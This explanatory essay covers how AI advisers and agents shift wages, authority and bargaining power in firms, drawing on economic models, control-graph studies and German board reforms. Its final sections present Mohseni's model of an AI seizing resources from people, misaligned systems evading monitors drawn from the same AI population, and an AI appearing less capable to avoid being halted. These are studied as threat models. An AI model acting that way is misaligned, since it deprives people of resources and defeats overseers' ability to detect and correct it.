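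The effects also depend on how much the AI knows. Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as people who were workers before it arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as people who were solvers. The same system could be basic in a country with a highly knowledgeable workforce and advanced in one with a less knowledgeable workforce.

The table applies their wage formulas to the case in their graphs, where people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $h$ is one half. The basic AI can solve 42.5 per cent of problems and the advanced one 85 per cent.

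| | Wage of someone who can solve nothing alone | Wage of someone who can solve 60% | Wage of someone who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that only advises | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| Basic AI that can work alone | 0.27 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that only advises | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI that can work alone | 0.43 | 0.70 | 2.00 |

A basic AI that can work alone hurts the least knowledgeable people by competing with them for routine work. It also draws the best problem solvers away to supervise AI agents, so the remaining human workers get help from people who know less. An advanced AI that can work alone gives the least knowledgeable people better answers, but a firm has to pay as much for each agent as the agent could have earned by working.

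If the AI can only advise, its computing power has no other use, and Ide and Talamàs assume there is more than enough of it. Its price therefore falls to zero, and workers keep the full value of the advice. The most knowledgeable people prefer an AI that can work alone because it gives them cheap workers, whereas an AI that only advises competes with them as advisers.

Total output is higher when AI can work alone, because a ban on working alone leaves computing power idle. Part of the extra output goes to whoever owns the computers. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulators who limit what AI may do on its own must choose between more output and less inequality.

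Wages in this model are a poor guide to who decides. With an advanced AI adviser, the person who can solve nothing alone produces far more and earns more than twice as much as she did without AI. But all the answers come from the AI, and she has no more say over the work than before.

Someone can also move up a level without gaining income. When a basic AI that can work alone arrives, the person who can solve 60 per cent of problems moves from worker to solver, but her wage falls slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68. The most knowledgeable solver has power over fewer subordinates, because she now supervises three or four AI agents instead of helping between eight and nine people. Yet she can afford to do more, because her wage rises from 1.58 to 2.00.

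### What the model assumes

Ide and Talamàs's model holds people's knowledge fixed, but in Garicano's theory people choose how much to learn, and they learn less when asking for help becomes easier. A free AI adviser makes asking very easy. If workers respond as Garicano's theory predicts, they will solve fewer problems without help, so they will lose more if the adviser becomes unavailable or expensive.

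The model also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so anyone who knows more can solve every problem that someone who knows less can. In the department, an analyst might be much worse at statistics than the planning system and still be the only one who knows why a client's sales figures are wrong every December. She could have more say than her place on a single scale would suggest.

Competition is another important assumption. Advice is free because many owners of computing power have more of it than they can use. A company that controlled the only good adviser could charge for its answers and keep much of the gain that the table shows for the least knowledgeable workers.

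Nobody is unemployed in the main model, because it contains more work than people and AI agents together can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider a case where computing power is so plentiful that work runs out, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If the AI can solve every problem, its arrival makes the most knowledgeable people worse off too.

### Novices and experts

Ide and Talamàs cite several experiments in which AI assistants helped the least skilled most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a customer support centre, where an assistant that suggested replies made less skilled staff significantly more productive but had little effect on experienced staff. Caplin and colleagues asked people to judge from photographs whether someone looked older than 21, and AI assistance helped those with lower ability more. The AI in both studies only gave advice, and the results fit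 the model's prediction for that case.

Other evidence is closer to what we would expect from AI that can work alone. Berger and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, job advertisements fell for white-collar work that needs little knowledge and rose for positions such as executive. But advertisements can fall for unrelated reasons, such as higher interest rates, and they show what firms expect to need, not how AI affected people already in those jobs.

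Reports from professional firms suggest that junior staff can gain or lose power when technology takes over some of their work. Beane and Anthony found that junior analysts in investment banks had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve them. The model predicts this for a basic AI that can work alone, since the best solvers switch to supervising AI. In a 2022 survey of lawyers who work on mergers, by contrast, automated document review had let junior lawyers spend more time on clients and legal analysis. Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from particular industries, but it shows why "junior staff" may be too broad a category. A lawyer who stops checking documents and starts advising clients probably has more say over her work, while a banker who loses contact with the partners may never learn enough to gain more say over his.

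The productivity results don't show whether novices gained more say. A support agent may resolve more calls because the assistant taught her how, or because she copies its replies. If she has learned, she can solve more problems herself, like the workers in Garicano's model when learning gets easier, but if she is copying, she passes her problems to the software. Researchers could find out which by taking the assistant away for a week and counting the calls she still resolves.

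Asking people whether they feel more in control would not show whether they have more power. Melbourne Business School's *How will AI shape organisational power dynamics?* reports a 2026 talk by Nathanael Fast, who studies power at the University of Southern California. Fast says people feel more agency when they use language models to find information and make decisions, but he does not think this necessarily gives them more power. A worker can feel more in control of her job while worrying that AI will replace her. The article gives no figures for these findings.

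### Software that assigns, monitors and rates work

Other software gives workers instructions instead of advice. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as using software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers have traditionally done. It lists 15 uses. Four give instructions, for example by allocating schedules and work activities. Seven monitor workers, including their speed, their location, and the tone of their calls and emails. The other four evaluate workers, which includes setting targets and punishing poor performance.

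The OECD surveyed employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that algorithmic management tools are already widely used in most of these countries, though evaluation tools are very common only in the United States. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, a secondary account of the survey, puts adoption at 90 per cent of American firms and 79 per cent of European ones. If a firm counts as an adopter because it schedules shifts by software, these figures are a poor measure of how many decisions the software makes.

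Bloom and colleagues measured workers' autonomy by who decides the pace of work and who allocates tasks. Software that allocates tasks and tracks speed can take over both decisions. In their survey, workers mostly decided the pace in only 11 per cent of cases and the allocation of tasks in 12 per cent. Where that is still typical, most workers had little control over these decisions before the software was introduced, and it may take more power from supervisors than from the people under them.

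Workers can still lose smaller freedoms that such a measure leaves out. Software can record how long someone rests between jobs, which a supervisor who walks past twice a day can't do. Someone whose calls are scored for tone may stop handling difficult customers in her own way. In Garicano's terms, monitoring makes communication easier, because it sends information up the firm without anybody having to ask. Managers can then decide things they used to leave to workers because they never knew about them.

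The managers in the OECD survey thought the tools often improved their decisions and their job satisfaction. They also worried that the tools left it unclear who was accountable, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough. A manager who approves a bad rating without understanding it keeps her formal authority but loses some of her real authority, even if the software rates workers better than she did.

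The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), so the results are better evidence of what firms do than of what workers lose. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, calls the adoption rates alarming and the protections for workers inadequate. Both TUAC and the managers have an interest in the matter, and a survey of the workers under those managers would be a better test of the effect on workers.

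### What happens to the levels in between

Middle managers answer questions from below and pass on instructions from above. An AI adviser can answer the questions, and scheduling software can do much of the work of passing on instructions. This could reduce the number of managers a firm needs. Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers in firms with CAD/CAM had about 28 per cent more people reporting to them. If every manager in a firm had 28 per cent more workers and the total number of workers stayed the same, the firm would need about 22 per cent fewer managers. Firms with ERP were also more likely to have several plants, which Bloom and colleagues take as a sign that headquarters could oversee more plant managers.

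When spans widen, a firm may remove a whole layer or keep the same number of levels with fewer managers at each. Ide and Talamàs's main model cannot show which happens, since its firms have at most two levels. They suggest that in firms with more levels, workers could ask an advanced AI adviser first and take only the hardest questions to a person. The most knowledgeable people could then help more workers, because each would need less of their time.

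Workers do not necessarily gain the decisions that a middle manager loses. Suppose the department once had a deputy head who assigned the work and answered the analysts' questions. If the analysts learned enough to divide up the work and solve the problems themselves, they would take over her decisions. If the planning system replaced her, the analysts would decide no more than before, and they would lose a deputy who could explain an assignment or change it when they objected.

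## How influence can grow at several levels at once

The deputy head directed the analysts, but their objections also influenced her. Suppose she had begun to consult them before assigning work. If she and an analyst wanted different things from an assignment, only one of them could get her way. But she might learn which analyst worked well with which client, and the analysts might stop quietly ignoring her plans once they had helped make them. Over a year, she and the analysts could all influence more of the department's work than before.

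### Mills, Parsons and Follett

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small circle of corporate, military and political leaders made the most important decisions in the United States, while ordinary people had less and less say. He treated power mainly as something some people hold by keeping it from others. The sociologist Talcott Parsons objected in 1957 that Mills had asked only who gets power and had ignored how a society produces it and what it is for. The dictionary entry *collective and distributive power* explains the distinction Parsons drew. Distributive power is the power of A over B, and where its amount is fixed, one can gain it only if the other loses it. Collective power is the joint power of A and B, who can increase their power over a third party by cooperating.

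In 1963 Parsons compared power to the money that banks create. Suppose savers deposit 100 in a bank and the bank lends 80 to a builder. The savers still have 100 to spend and the builder has 80, so together they have 180, as long as the savers don't all withdraw at once. Parsons thought voters lend their support to elected leaders in a similar way. The leaders can then commit the country to projects that no group of voters could organise, and the voters can still withdraw their support at the next election. If people lose confidence, power shrinks as credit does in a bank run, and leaders have to resort to force.

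Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, rejected the comparison between power and money. He argued that power rests on command of force and exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. He also thought that power, unlike money, creates a hierarchical relation between people. Anthony Giddens complained in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the one it was meant to replace, because it set aside most of the disputed points.

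The comparison with banking shows how total influence could grow, but it doesn't show well who benefits in a firm. Savers gain from lending because they can take their money back. The analysts can't vote the head out, and an analyst who can't afford to quit can withdraw little support. The head can do more because the analysts follow her instructions, but they don't gain anything from that alone.

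The management thinker Mary Parker Follett described something like collective power in the 1920s. In a passage that the consultant Esther Derby quotes, Follett contrasted power-over with power-with, "a jointly developed power, a co-active, not coercive power". According to IESE Business School, she thought managers should ask how everyone could get control of a situation together, instead of how to get control of people. For example, the analyst understands the client's odd December figures and the head knows what the client will use the forecast for, so together they can produce a better forecast than either could alone.

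Follett also thought people could often resolve a conflict without anybody giving way. In *Constructive Conflict*, she describes a library room where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door, so the other reader got fresh air and she avoided the draught. This worked because the next room was empty, and the department may have no similar option when its computing time runs short.

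### The control graph

In *Control in Organizations* (1962), the psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum wrote that many administrators assume the amount of control in a group is fixed, so giving one person more leaves others with less. He thought this assumption was wrong, and he had a way to test it. He defined control as any process in which a person or group intentionally affects what another will do, which is close to power-over. Control in this sense can run up a hierarchy as well as down.

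Researchers ask members of an organisation how much influence each level has there, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. They plot the average rating for each level, from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, and join the points to make a control graph. The graph's slope shows how unequal influence is between levels, and its average height shows the total amount of influence. The table gives invented ratings for one organisation and two ways it might change.

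| | At first | Influence moves down | Influence grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Supervisors | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Workers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average height | 3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Average drop per level | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head's share of the total | 44% | 33% | 38% |

In the second column, the workers gain exactly what the head loses. In the third, every level has more influence than at first, and the slope is flatter. The head's share of the total falls in both, though she loses influence only in the second.

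Tannenbaum explained how this growth could happen by comparing two supervisors. One leaves his subordinates alone and ignores what they want, so neither side influences the other. The other talks to them often and acts on their suggestions, and they respond to his requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side raises 20 matters a month. In the first group, the supervisor gets his way on 5 and the subordinates on 3. In the second, the figures are 15 and 12. Both can rise because a request about deadlines doesn't usually compete with a suggestion about equipment. If every suggestion contradicted a different one of his requests, the two figures could never add up to more than 20.

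A more powerful supervisor can also be good for the people below. Tannenbaum cites research by Donald Pelz, who found that good supervisory practice made little difference to subordinates unless the supervisor had influence with her own superiors. A supervisor who only passes on orders can listen to complaints but can't act on them.

### What the studies found

Several studies compared control graphs with performance.

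| Organisations | Comparison | Who had more influence in the better performers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 departments of a service company | Most and least productive thirds | Workers, supervisors and managers |
| 40 insurance agencies | High and low sales | Sales agents, district agents and general agents |
| 4 trade unions | More and less effective | Members and officers taken together |
| Over 100 local Leagues of Women Voters | More and less effective, as rated by the national office | Members, while leaders had no less |
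| 30 car dealerships | Sales growth and other measures | No relationship |

The 31 departments are a fairly good comparison because they all did much the same work and the company kept careful records of their productivity. Rensis Likert analysed them and concluded that the managers of the best departments had made the "influence pie" bigger by listening to their staff and trusting them more. In *Control and Effectiveness in a Voluntary Organization*, Tannenbaum (1961) started with two hypotheses about the Leagues: that a League would be more effective if its members had more influence relative to its leaders, and that it would be more effective if its total control was higher. Tannenbaum suggested that total control might matter less at the dealerships, where salesmen compete with one another and have little need to coordinate.

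In the unions, members and leaders may both have gained influence at their employer's expense. The personnel manager at one plant said that the most powerful union kept management "on its toes". This fits Parsons's definition of collective power, since members and leaders together had more power over a third party, the employer. A control graph of the union alone would show their gain but not any loss of influence by the employer.

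A study by Floyd Mann and Richard Hoffman is more relevant to this question because it compares an older power plant with a newer, more automated one. The table gives the workers' ratings.

| | Older plant | Newer plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| Average | 3.21 | 3.70 |

Foremen in the newer plant had much more influence than those in the older one, and the workers under them had more too. The front office had about the same amount in both plants, so its share of the total was smaller in the newer plant, at 40 per cent compared with 47. Workers in the newer plant complained less often that their foremen were bossy, and 66 per cent were very satisfied with their foreman, compared with 36 per cent in the older plant. However, they reported more often that the work made them nervous.

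But the two plants may have differed in many ways besides automation, and the average combines answers to differently worded questions. The workers' rating, for instance, measured how much say their foreman *gave* them. The newer plant also employed fewer people. A survey of its workers can show that they were not subservient, but it leaves out anyone automation had made obsolete.

### What the ratings leave out

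High ratings at every level may partly reflect mood, because workers in a successful department might feel well disposed towards everyone. Their ratings would then raise the graph without any real change in influence. Success may also lead managers to share influence, if they relax and consult people more when sales are good. Either could produce the correlations in the table, even if sharing influence did not improve performance.

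An experiment with about 200 clerks avoids some of these problems. Their company let them make decisions about work assignments, holidays, breaks and overtime that higher levels had made before. The clerks then reported having more control, but did not report a corresponding loss of control by their supervisors and managers. The clerks' morale and productivity also rose. Yet the higher levels had given up those decisions, so either they gained influence over something else or the ratings did not reflect their loss.

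Productivity also rose in a second group of clerks, whose control the company had *reduced*. Their morale, loyalty and motivation fell, and Tannenbaum doubted that the arrangement could last. He mentions these results only in a footnote, but the rise in productivity greatly weakens the case that sharing influence improves performance. At most, the experiment suggests that a firm can give clerks more say without losing output over the period studied.

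In 1974, Steven Lukes argued that people can exercise power over others by shaping what those others want, so that no conflict comes into the open. Ratings would miss this kind of power. For example, if the planning system showed the analysts only projects that suited its schedule, then after a year they might propose just the projects it would have assigned anyway. It would accept nearly all their proposals, so they would truthfully report that it listened to them.

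The clerks' experiment gives some reason to take Lukes's argument seriously. After a year, Tannenbaum found that the clerks' personalities had changed slightly to fit the pattern of control they worked under. A clerk who has learned to prefer following rules may not miss the decisions she no longer makes. Lukes's argument is hard to test, though, because one could say of any satisfied worker that somebody else had shaped her wishes. Researchers could partly test it by showing the analysts the projects that the system had left out and seeing whether they still made the same proposals.

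Even if the ratings were accurate, they would measure power-over, and people at every level could have more of it without anyone having more freedom. Members of the most effective union behaved more alike than members of the least effective one. Workers in the departments with high total control also behaved more alike. Tannenbaum wrote of the influential member that "while he controls more, he is not controlled less". An analyst whose colleagues listen to her may also have to listen to them more, and may have less choice about how to do her own work.

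### Workers on company boards

Law can give a lower level a formal share in decisions, and a change in the law can show the effects more clearly than a survey. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) studies such a change in Germany. Stock corporations there have a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives, sets their pay, and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. Until August 1994, workers elected at least a third of this board in nearly all stock corporations, whatever their size.

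A reform then ended the requirement for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees to have worker representatives. The government had wanted to end it for existing corporations too, but the opposition wanted to keep it for all. Under a last-minute compromise, corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep their worker representatives permanently, while small ones founded from that day on could not have any. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29 per cent of the seats in those founded before the cutoff and about 3 per cent in those founded after it.

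Jäger and colleagues compared wages and investment at corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff and at corporations founded in the two years after it. The two groups had a similar mix of industries and survived at similar rates. To check that a firm's age did not explain the results, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

In an influential 1979 theory, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that worker representation on boards would reduce investment, wages and output, leaving both workers and owners worse off. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring in 130. Once the owners have paid for it, workers with enough power could demand a third of the 130, leaving the owners about 87, less than they paid. Owners who foresee this won't buy the machine, so the firm produces less and has less to share with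 its workers.

| Outcome | Estimated difference in firms with worker seats | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, adjusted for who works there | 0.4 to 2.3% higher | Could be zero; the more precise estimates rule out more than about 4% |
| Workers' share of value added | About 3 percentage points lower in most estimates | Could be zero |
| Value added per worker | 2 to 8% higher in the main comparisons | Could be zero |
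| Fixed assets per worker | About 55 to 80% higher | Probably above zero, but very imprecise |
| Profits | No clear difference | No data on dividends |

The results contradict Jensen and Meckling's prediction about investment. The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction, because the wage comparison included only 229 stock corporations and fewer had data on assets. In an earlier version of the study, Jäger and colleagues reported that worker seats reduced outsourcing and raised the share of income that went to capital. Both effects were closer to zero in the smaller sample they used later.

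### Did the owners lose power?

Measured by pay, the reform shifted hardly any power. Its effect was at most about 4 per cent, while researchers typically estimate that American union members earn 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-members. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) makes this comparison. Workers in firms with worker board seats also received no larger a share of any extra value their firm produced than workers in firms without them. In both groups, firms with 10 per cent more value added per worker paid only about 0.7 per cent more.

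This is less surprising if one counts votes instead of seats. On a board of nine with three worker representatives, the owners' share of the seats falls from 100 per cent to 67, but they still win every vote on which they agree. Jäger and colleagues, drawing on Aghion and Tirole's theory, suggest that a minority would have real authority only over matters unimportant to the owners, which are unlikely to include wages. The supervisory board also doesn't set wages directly. Most of its votes are unanimous, which could equally mean that the worker representatives persuade the owners before the vote or that the representatives don't resist.

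Investment is harder to interpret. Worker representatives often favour it because it makes jobs more secure, and one at Siemens said his aim was to protect the company over the long term. If they also brought useful knowledge to the board, the firm might have found better investments, and owners and workers could both have gained. But if the owners would rather have taken the money as dividends, the extra investment was partly a transfer from them to the workers, or to managers who wanted to run a bigger firm. The study has no data on dividends, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

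The owners' behaviour suggests that any loss was small. If worker seats had been a heavy burden, the proportion of new firms choosing to become stock corporations should have jumped once the requirement ended, but it did not. Owners also did not delay founding their firms until after the cutoff, but this is weaker evidence because the compromise left them only weeks to react. Some shareholders of older corporations did object, however. They challenged the cutoff in court, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014.

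The German reform is a poor example of power growing at both levels because workers' measurable gains were so small. It does show that a firm can give workers a third of the board seats without a visible collapse in investment or profits, but the owners had kept the majority. Larger transfers may work differently. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, who found that wages rose by 6 per cent after iron, steel and mining companies had to give workers half the seats in 1951. Svejnar used average wages for whole industries, which makes it harder to rule out other causes, and the wage figure doesn't show what the owners lost.

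Finland offers better evidence that both sides can gain. A 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and let firms and workers negotiate its form. In practice, firms mostly shared information with workers and consulted them, and there was little change in who had the final say. Jäger and Schoefer, who studied the reform with Jarkko Harju, report small increases in wages and larger ones in productivity, with no sign of harm to the firms. Firms also don't seem to keep their workforce just below the size at which such laws apply.

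The effects are small in other places too. Recent work on large French firms, where relations between workers and managers are more hostile, found results similar to those in Germany and Finland. In a study of 14 European democracies, Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy examined 10 major reforms and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or workers' share of national income, though their estimates for whole countries were imprecise. Jäger and Schoefer think the effects are small partly because the laws give workers little formal authority, and partly because many European managers already consult their workers informally, so a board seat may add little to workers' influence.

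## Replacement: bargaining power when the lower level is no longer needed

An employer that needs its workers has a reason to listen to them, whether or not the law gives them board seats. Their bargaining power depends on what they can withhold, or the losses they can impose on the employer, if the two sides fail to agree. When a machine can do the work, the workers have less to withhold, and their terms of employment can get worse without anyone giving them a new order.

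Suppose an analyst could earn 20 a year as a freelancer, in invented units, and her department produces 100 with her and 40 without her. The 20 and 40 are their disagreement points, which are what each side gets if bargaining fails. Together they produce 40 more than they would apart. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over these points. When they are dividing money, this splits the extra 40 equally, so she gets 40 and the department keeps 60.

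Then the planning system learns parts of her job, and later other firms buy similar systems.

| Department's output without her | What she can earn elsewhere | What she gets | What the department gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| 85 | 20 | 20, after leaving | 85 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90 |

In the second row she does the same work and the department still produces 100, but her pay falls from 40 to 25 because the department would lose less if she left. In the third row she is obsolete, since she and the department produce 105 apart and only 100 together. In the fourth row similar systems have taken most of her freelance clients, so she returns to the department for 10 and accepts its conditions. The department could do just as well without her in the third and fourth rows, so she has become subservient only because her alternative is worse.

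Both sides prefer this last deal to no deal, but it pays her only a quarter of the 40 she got at first. Bargaining only keeps people from doing worse than their disagreement point, which may be far below what they used to have.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to humanity and AI as a whole. The preprint examines the hope that people and AI will continue to benefit each other because each will need the other. Mutualism is the biological term for a relationship between species that benefits both. Mohseni mostly treats all AI systems as one party, and assumes only that they act as if they had goals.

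The two parties divide one unit of resources. People get a share $x$ and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

$$u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1-e^{-1}$, or 0.632. If AI makes resources four times as productive for people ($s=4$), a share of 0.25 gives them the same payoff, because $4\times0.25=1$.

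The AI's output depends on its capability $\kappa$, which is how much it produces from a unit of resources, and on its independence $\theta$, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people:

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\kappa(1-x) & \text{if people get enough to keep supporting it,}\\ \theta\,\kappa(1-x) & \text{if they don't.}\end{cases}$$

"Enough" is a minimum share, $\bar{x}$, that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and people's payoff:

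$$u_A(x)=(1-\alpha)\,G(x)+\alpha\,u_H(x).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is its alignment. An AI with $\alpha=0$ gives people resources only to pay for what they supply.

Such an AI can take everything and do without people, which yields $\theta\kappa$, or leave them a share $x$ and get $\kappa(1-x)$ with their help. It gains from the second option only if $x<1-\theta$. People need a share of 0.25 to match their earlier payoff, so both sides can gain only while $\theta$ is below 0.75, assuming that $\bar{x}$ is smaller than 0.25. Capability multiplies both of the AI's payoffs, so it cancels out. An AI a hundred times as capable, but equally dependent on people, would be willing to give up the same share.

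That limit describes how much the AI could leave people, but how much they get depends on bargaining. If talks fail, people lose a fraction $\delta$ of their earlier payoff, perhaps through fighting or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The table shows the results of Mohseni's formulas with $s=4$, $\kappa=10$, $\delta=0.5$, a minimum share of 0.05, equal bargaining power and an AI that doesn't care about people.

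| AI's independence $\theta$ | Most the AI would give up | Share people get | People's payoff (0.632 before AI) | AI's output with the agreement | AI's output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.755 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.596 | 7.7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.323 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | No agreement | 0.316 | – | 10 |

While the AI needs people a good deal, both sides do much better together than apart. At an independence $\theta$ of 0.6, the AI would still gain from cooperating if it left people a quarter of the resources, but they settle for slightly less, which leaves them worse off than before AI. With these settings, people fall below their earlier payoff once $\theta$ passes about 0.54, well short of 0.75.

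If the AI has almost all the bargaining power, because it is more patient or can act faster, people's payoff drops to about 0.316 even when $\theta$ is zero, meaning the AI could produce nothing without them. The AI has to offer them only slightly more than they would get if talks failed. People in this position are subservient in much the same way as the analyst who came back for 10.

They could also have leverage by threatening to impose costs. Mohseni writes $\gamma$ for the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of its greatest possible output. An AI that doesn't care about people will then leave them their earlier payoff only if

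$$x_h<1-\theta+\gamma,$$

where $x_h$ is the share they need, here 0.25. Suppose people could destroy 5 units of output. Against an AI with a capability of 10, $\gamma$ is 0.5, which is enough even if the AI is fully independent. If its capability rises to 100 and people can still destroy only 5 units, $\gamma$ falls to 0.05. An independent AI that leaves people alone for fear of such damage would still do better if they weren't there, so Mohseni does not count this as mutualism.

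### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once people can neither withhold anything important nor impose a serious cost, they depend on the AI's alignment. A fully independent AI that leaves people the share $x_h$ loses $\kappa x_h$ of its own output, and people gain a payoff of $b_H=0.632$. To prefer this to leaving them nothing, it must give their payoff enough weight that $\alpha b_H$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)\kappa x_h$. The required alignment $\alpha^*$ is therefore

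$$\alpha^*\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+b_H}.$$

With $x_h=0.25$, this is at least 0.80 for a capability of 10 and at least 0.975 for a capability of 100, under any way of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, Mohseni's exact formula gives 0.87 and 0.985.

An alignment figure depends on the units in which we measure the two payoffs, so 0.80 does not mean that an AI shares four fifths of our values. Mohseni makes no claim about particular figures, but he does claim that the required alignment approaches 1 in any fixed units if the AI's goals are insatiable. Goals are insatiable if, as the AI's capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to the AI compared with what it is worth to people.

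Competition among AI systems could also make misaligned systems more common. Suppose systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned system leaves people a quarter of its resources, while a misaligned one keeps everything unless monitors catch it. If they catch it half the time and take 40 per cent of its resources, it loses 20 per cent on average, which is less than the aligned system gives away, so misaligned systems spread. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of half its resources, the misaligned system loses 45 per cent on average and dies out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection gets worse as misaligned ones multiply, and in this example they take over once they make up more than 44 per cent of the population. Mohseni also counts customers leaving and developers retiring a system as sanctions, so a company's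 ordinary choice of which model to keep could provide some of the penalty.

### Why being needed may not be enough

The department might need analysts without needing any particular one. Suppose it needs one analyst and six equally good ones apply. If one asks for 30, another can offer to work for 25, and this continues until the pay is barely better than the applicants' alternatives. Mohseni proves more generally that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input.

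An analyst who alone understands a client's odd December figures has more bargaining power, at least until she explains them to the planning system. The six could also improve their position by bargaining together, as a union does, because the department could no longer play them off against one another. People also gain if several AI systems compete for their help, because the bids can rise until people get the full value of that help. But that value is at most $1-\theta$, and copies of one model might not bid against each other.

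This result implies that power would stay with whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips or data centres. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls such an input. The elite stays above its earlier payoff with no alignment until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to avoid ending up worse off when independence is only 0.5. However, the example also gives everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the elite's advantages in both respects, they would need no alignment at 0.5 either, so the gap results from those two assumptions. The average payoff could still be higher than before AI while most people were worse off.

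Computing power can undercut people just as other people can. If an AI can produce a forecast for 2 pounds' worth of computing, an analyst can't charge more than 2 pounds for an equally good one. The economist Pascual Restrepo similarly concludes that if AI could do all the work that growth depends on, wages would fall to the cost of the computing needed to replace each worker. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before, while labour's share of the economy would approach zero. For instance, if total wages rose from 60 to 66 while the economy grew from 100 to 6,600, workers could buy slightly more than before, but their share would fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent.

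Other economists expect workers to lose in absolute terms too. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation raises wages at first, but they collapse as the economy approaches full automation. The path of wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, and fixed supplies of resources such as minerals worsen the outlook. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions whether automation would ever be complete. If computing power is limited, and some essential physical task would take more of it than exists, people will keep doing part of that task. They would then keep some leverage as a group, although each might still be easy to undercut.

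### Training a replacement

The weaker party can also lose leverage through something it agrees to do. Suppose the department wants the planning system to learn the job of the analyst who gets 40, and asks her to teach it. Afterwards the department could produce 110 without her, and she would be back to freelancing for 20. The department could promise her 50 a year for her help and still have 60 left, as much as it has now, plus whatever the system earned from new clients. But once the system has learned the job, the department would gain by breaking the promise. If she can't enforce it, she will refuse to teach the system, and neither side will get the extra money.

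Mohseni models the same problem between people and an AI that is becoming more powerful. People can halt its development and keep today's terms, or continue and accept whatever they can negotiate later. In his example, people halt an AI with no alignment in 65 per cent of the possible later situations, even though some other deal would have left both sides better off. Moderate alignment raises the figure to 86 per cent, because it improves today's terms and so gives people more to lose. The problem disappears only when alignment is nearly complete.

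A credible promise would also solve the problem. The analyst can sign a contract and enforce it in court, but a contract with an AI must bind a party that might later find a way around it. People also may not know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, every such AI has a reason to look less capable, including an aligned one that expects to do good.

### Objections

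The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 units of research or 20 finished forms, while an hour of a person's work can produce either 1 unit of research or 10 forms. The AI is better at both, but in the half hour it needs to finish 10 forms, it could produce 50 units of research. If computing is limited, it therefore makes sense to leave the forms to the person.

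Mohseni accepts that people would then add something, so $\theta$ would be below 1, but replies that they need to add enough to live as well as before. If they add 5 per cent to the AI's output, the AI will give them at most 5 per cent of the resources, when they need 25 per cent. They can't claim even that 5 per cent if other people can fill in the forms just as well. Smith himself makes an exception for a world in which energy could be turned into more computing, since starving people and using their energy for AI might then be profitable.

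The share people need is not fixed, though. If AI made resources 25 times as productive in human hands instead of four times, people would need only 4 per cent, and the 5 per cent would cover it. The forecasts that follow from Smith's argument and Mohseni's reply therefore differ mainly in how fast people's needs shrink compared with their contribution. Technology can reduce the land and energy needed to feed someone, but Mohseni doubts that it can do so without limit.

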